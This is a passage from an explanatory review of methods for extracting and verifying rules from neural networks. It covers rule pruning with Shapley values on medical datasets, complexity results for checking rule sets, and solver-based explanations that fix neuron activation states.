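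In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 extracted rules, each with one to three conditions. They answered most of the questions correctly and took about 74 seconds per task on average, though one of them had trouble understanding that all of a rule's conditions must be true at the same time.

These experiments used far smaller rule sets than the image experiments. Reading the 22,233 rules for animals and vehicles at one second each would take more than six hours. Boutay and colleagues attribute the large number of rules to visual variety. Digits are usually centred and similar in size, so one rule for the digit 0 covers 3,362 training images, but a cat can appear anywhere in a picture, at any size and from any angle. The researchers also require every training image to have a rule, and every rule to match the network perfectly on the training images, so they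 can't use broad rules with a few exceptions.

Individual rules are short, averaging three or four conditions, and some make sense. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches that look like parts of a 9 and one near the bottom that does *not* look like part of an 8, because an 8 could satisfy the other three conditions. A stranger rule, for trucks, requires a patch that looks like part of a frog, probably because of the colours on the front of the truck, and another that looks like part of a ship. To understand these conditions, a reader must know how the small patch network works, but that network is another black box. It classified only about a third of the patches in this collection correctly.

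### Keeping only the rules that matter

If a rule set is too long, one can try to remove rules without losing much accuracy. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie did this for two medical datasets. They trained a network on each, fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, and turned the tree's paths into rules. This gave 14 rules for classifying breast tumours as benign or malignant and 31 for predicting diabetes. They then compared three ways of choosing which rules to keep.

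The most direct test was to remove rules and measure the change in accuracy. For breast cancer, this meant testing all 469 possible removals of one, two or three rules. Accuracy fell from 89% to 36% without Rule 3, but rose to 92% when Rules 5, 7 and 14 were removed together.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules, so they also tried a shortcut. They ranked the rules by how important their features were in the decision tree, then tested the promising ones.

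The third way used Shapley values, which measure how much a rule adds on average to different combinations of the other rules. Suppose Rule A alone gives a tumour a score of 0.6 for "malignant", Rule B alone gives 0.4, and both together give 0.7. Rule A adds 0.6 on its own and 0.3 when combined with Rule B, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. Rule B adds 0.4 on its own and 0.1 when combined with Rule A, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the joint score of 0.7.

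The table shows the accuracy of each version, with the number of rules in brackets:

| Version | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14) | 72% (31) |
| Best result from removing rules | 92% (11) | 73% (28) |
| Ranking by feature importance | 90% (5) | 66% (11) |
| Highest Shapley values | 92% (4) | 73% (8) |

Four rules with at most four conditions each are short enough for anyone to read. Some of the 14 rules conflicted with others, which could partly explain why these four do better than the full set. The dataset is also small, so a difference of three percentage points would be only 17 cases even if the test had included all 569.

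Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but give no figure for it, so it is unknown how well the four rules describe the network. With only two classes, accuracies of 94% and 92% mean that the network and the rules agree on between 86% and 98% of cases. For diabetes, the range is 50% to 96%. The team chose the rules for their accuracy and their effect on the rule program's own output, neither of which favours agreement with the network. They rebuilt the chosen rules as a program that cannot give an answer the rules don't allow. Like VIPER's proofs about Pong, this guarantee applies to the replacement and not to the original network.

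### Three questions about a set of rules

Tests can find mistakes in rules but cannot show that there are none. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, examines how hard it is to answer three questions with certainty:

- Do the rules hold for a given network, whatever the input?
- Do they contradict one another, so that no network could obey them all?
- Do they cover every input, leaving only one possible output for each?

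The last two questions concern only the rules. Take "IF savings THEN approve" and "IF debts THEN refuse". A decision table lists every combination:

| Savings | Debts | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | approve |
| no | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | approve and refuse |
| no | no | nothing |

The third row is a contradiction and the fourth is a gap. Researchers have long used such tables for rules found in data. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) redrew credit rules extracted from a neural network in this form. Vanthienen, Mues and Timmermans used tables to make faulty rule sets complete and consistent. But the number of rows doubles with every extra yes-or-no condition.

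Wurm proves that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case, unless P = NP. The results for ReLU networks are as follows:

| Question | Rules with thresholds, oblique rules, M-of-N rules | Monotonicity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules hold for this network? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Could any network obey them all? | coNP-hard | always yes |
| Do they fix the output for every input? | coNP-hard | always no |

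A coNP-hard question is at least as hard as every question in coNP. Under a monotonicity rule, an output never falls when certain inputs rise or fall, as in "more income and less debt never lower the score". A network that always gives the same output satisfies every such rule, so these rules never contradict one another or determine the output.

The first question is in coNP because a false rule has a disproof, based on activation patterns, that can be checked quickly. Consider the rule "IF a > 0.7 AND b < 0.3 THEN alarm". Under the pattern (1, 0), the alarm's score is a − b − 0.5, so a counterexample must satisfy a > 0.7, b < 0.3 and a − b ≤ 0.5. The readings a = 0.72 and b = 0.28 meet all three conditions, so the rule is false. In a larger network, the disproof lists the full pattern and which side of each rule's thresholds the input lies on. Fixing these leaves a set of linear inequalities,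 which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

If we change the thresholds to 0.75 and 0.25, the inequalities for (1, 0) have no solution. The other patterns require b to be at least as high as a, which the conditions exclude, so the new rule is true. We had to check every pattern to prove this, and a large network can have far too many to check.

Contradictions are hard to detect because rules can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose one rule requires the output to always be 0, while others require it to be 1 for every solution of the puzzle. These rules contradict each other exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for contradictions would also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

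These results, like the earlier ones on explaining networks, concern the worst case. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Prophecy had already proved some of its rules within limited regions.

Wurm proves that a finite set of rules can be free of contradictions and fix the output for every input only if the network always gives the same output. The theorem covers threshold, oblique and M-of-N rules. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so if it varies at all, it slopes somewhere, and within that slope there is a small box of inputs that all satisfy the same rules. Shifting the slope slightly inside this box gives each input there an output that the original network gave to another input in the box. The result is a different network that still obeys every rule.

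The theorem concerns the exact number a network outputs, so it is less of a problem for rule extraction than it sounds. The alarm's two rules and their default determine every decision but not the score, and people usually want to know about the decision. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that conclude with a formula, such as "IF a > b THEN score = a − b − 0.5".

### Explanations from fixed neurons

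A less ambitious aim is to start from a single decision and prove an explanation that covers as many other inputs as possible, rather than prove rules for every input. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses activation patterns to do this for deeper networks than earlier logic-based methods could handle.

The alarm sounds for the readings (0.9, 0.2), so the statements "the readings are exactly 0.9 and 0.2" and "the alarm stays silent" cannot both be true. A program called a solver proves this, and a technique called Craig interpolation then uses the proof to construct a third statement. This statement must follow from the first, contradict the second, and use only the variables they share, which here are a and b. One possible result is a − b > 0.5. The alarm sounds whenever this condition holds, which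 includes many other pairs of readings.

In a deep network, the proof is the bottleneck because ten layers of 50 neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰⁰ activation patterns. Kolárik and colleagues reduce the work by fixing neurons in the state they have for the original input. At (0.9, 0.2), h1 is on and h2 is off. With both fixed, "the alarm stays silent" becomes the single inequality a − b − 0.5 ≤ 0, and the solver doesn't have to consider other on/off combinations.

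An explanation found this way might be wrong for inputs that change a fixed neuron's state. The method therefore adds the fixed states as conditions, here a − b > 0 and b − a ≤ 0. Kolárik and colleagues prove that the combined statement is always correct for the original network. In this example, the added conditions are redundant, so the explanation is still a − b > 0.5.

They tested three versions:

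- **Fixing all neurons** leaves the solver the fewest alternatives.
- **Guiding all neurons** only tells the solver which state to try first. Every state remains possible, so the explanation needs no extra conditions.
- **The hybrid version** looks for a slightly altered input that the network puts in a different class. Neurons that switch on or off between the two inputs stay free, and the method fixes the rest.

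The tests used images of traffic signs, digits and everyday objects, and medical data on heart-attack risk and obesity. For each dataset, Kolárik and colleagues tried to explain 100 network decisions. The networks had up to 14 layers for images and up to eight for medical data, with 50 neurons in each hidden layer. Each explanation had a time limit of between 5 and 15 minutes.

The same approach without fixing or guiding never finished on networks with more than four layers. Fixing all neurons was fastest for the medical data and the traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and objects because the many constraints slowed the solver. The hybrid version avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest. All three were much faster on images than VeriX, a leading earlier tool that relaxes one input feature at a time, but VeriX was slightly faster on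 the heart data.

VeriX's explanations limit each feature separately, as in "a is above 0.85 and b is below 0.3", so they cannot express a relation like a − b > 0.5. For images of digits, they allowed only a few isolated pixels to become darker, while the new explanations allowed many more.

In practice, fixing neurons made explanations broader, although one would expect it to make them narrower. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation from the version with all neurons fixed contained the corresponding one from the guided version. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region in which the neurons keep their states is still large, and that its simpler shape makes it easier to generalise from the proof.

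The method timed out more often on networks with 200 neurons per layer. It was tested only on fully connected networks, in which every neuron is linked to every neuron in the next layer, though Kolárik and colleagues expect it to work for convolutional networks too. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers, so a proof might not hold for inputs very close to a decision boundary.

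The explanations are also hard to read. Written as formulas, they can take up megabytes, while VeriX's take kilobytes. Kolárik and colleagues make them usable by computing pictures from them, such as the darkened digits or a two-dimensional slice of the region an explanation covers. Each picture takes seconds to produce but shows only part of the explanation, so the reader has to rely on the solver for the rest.
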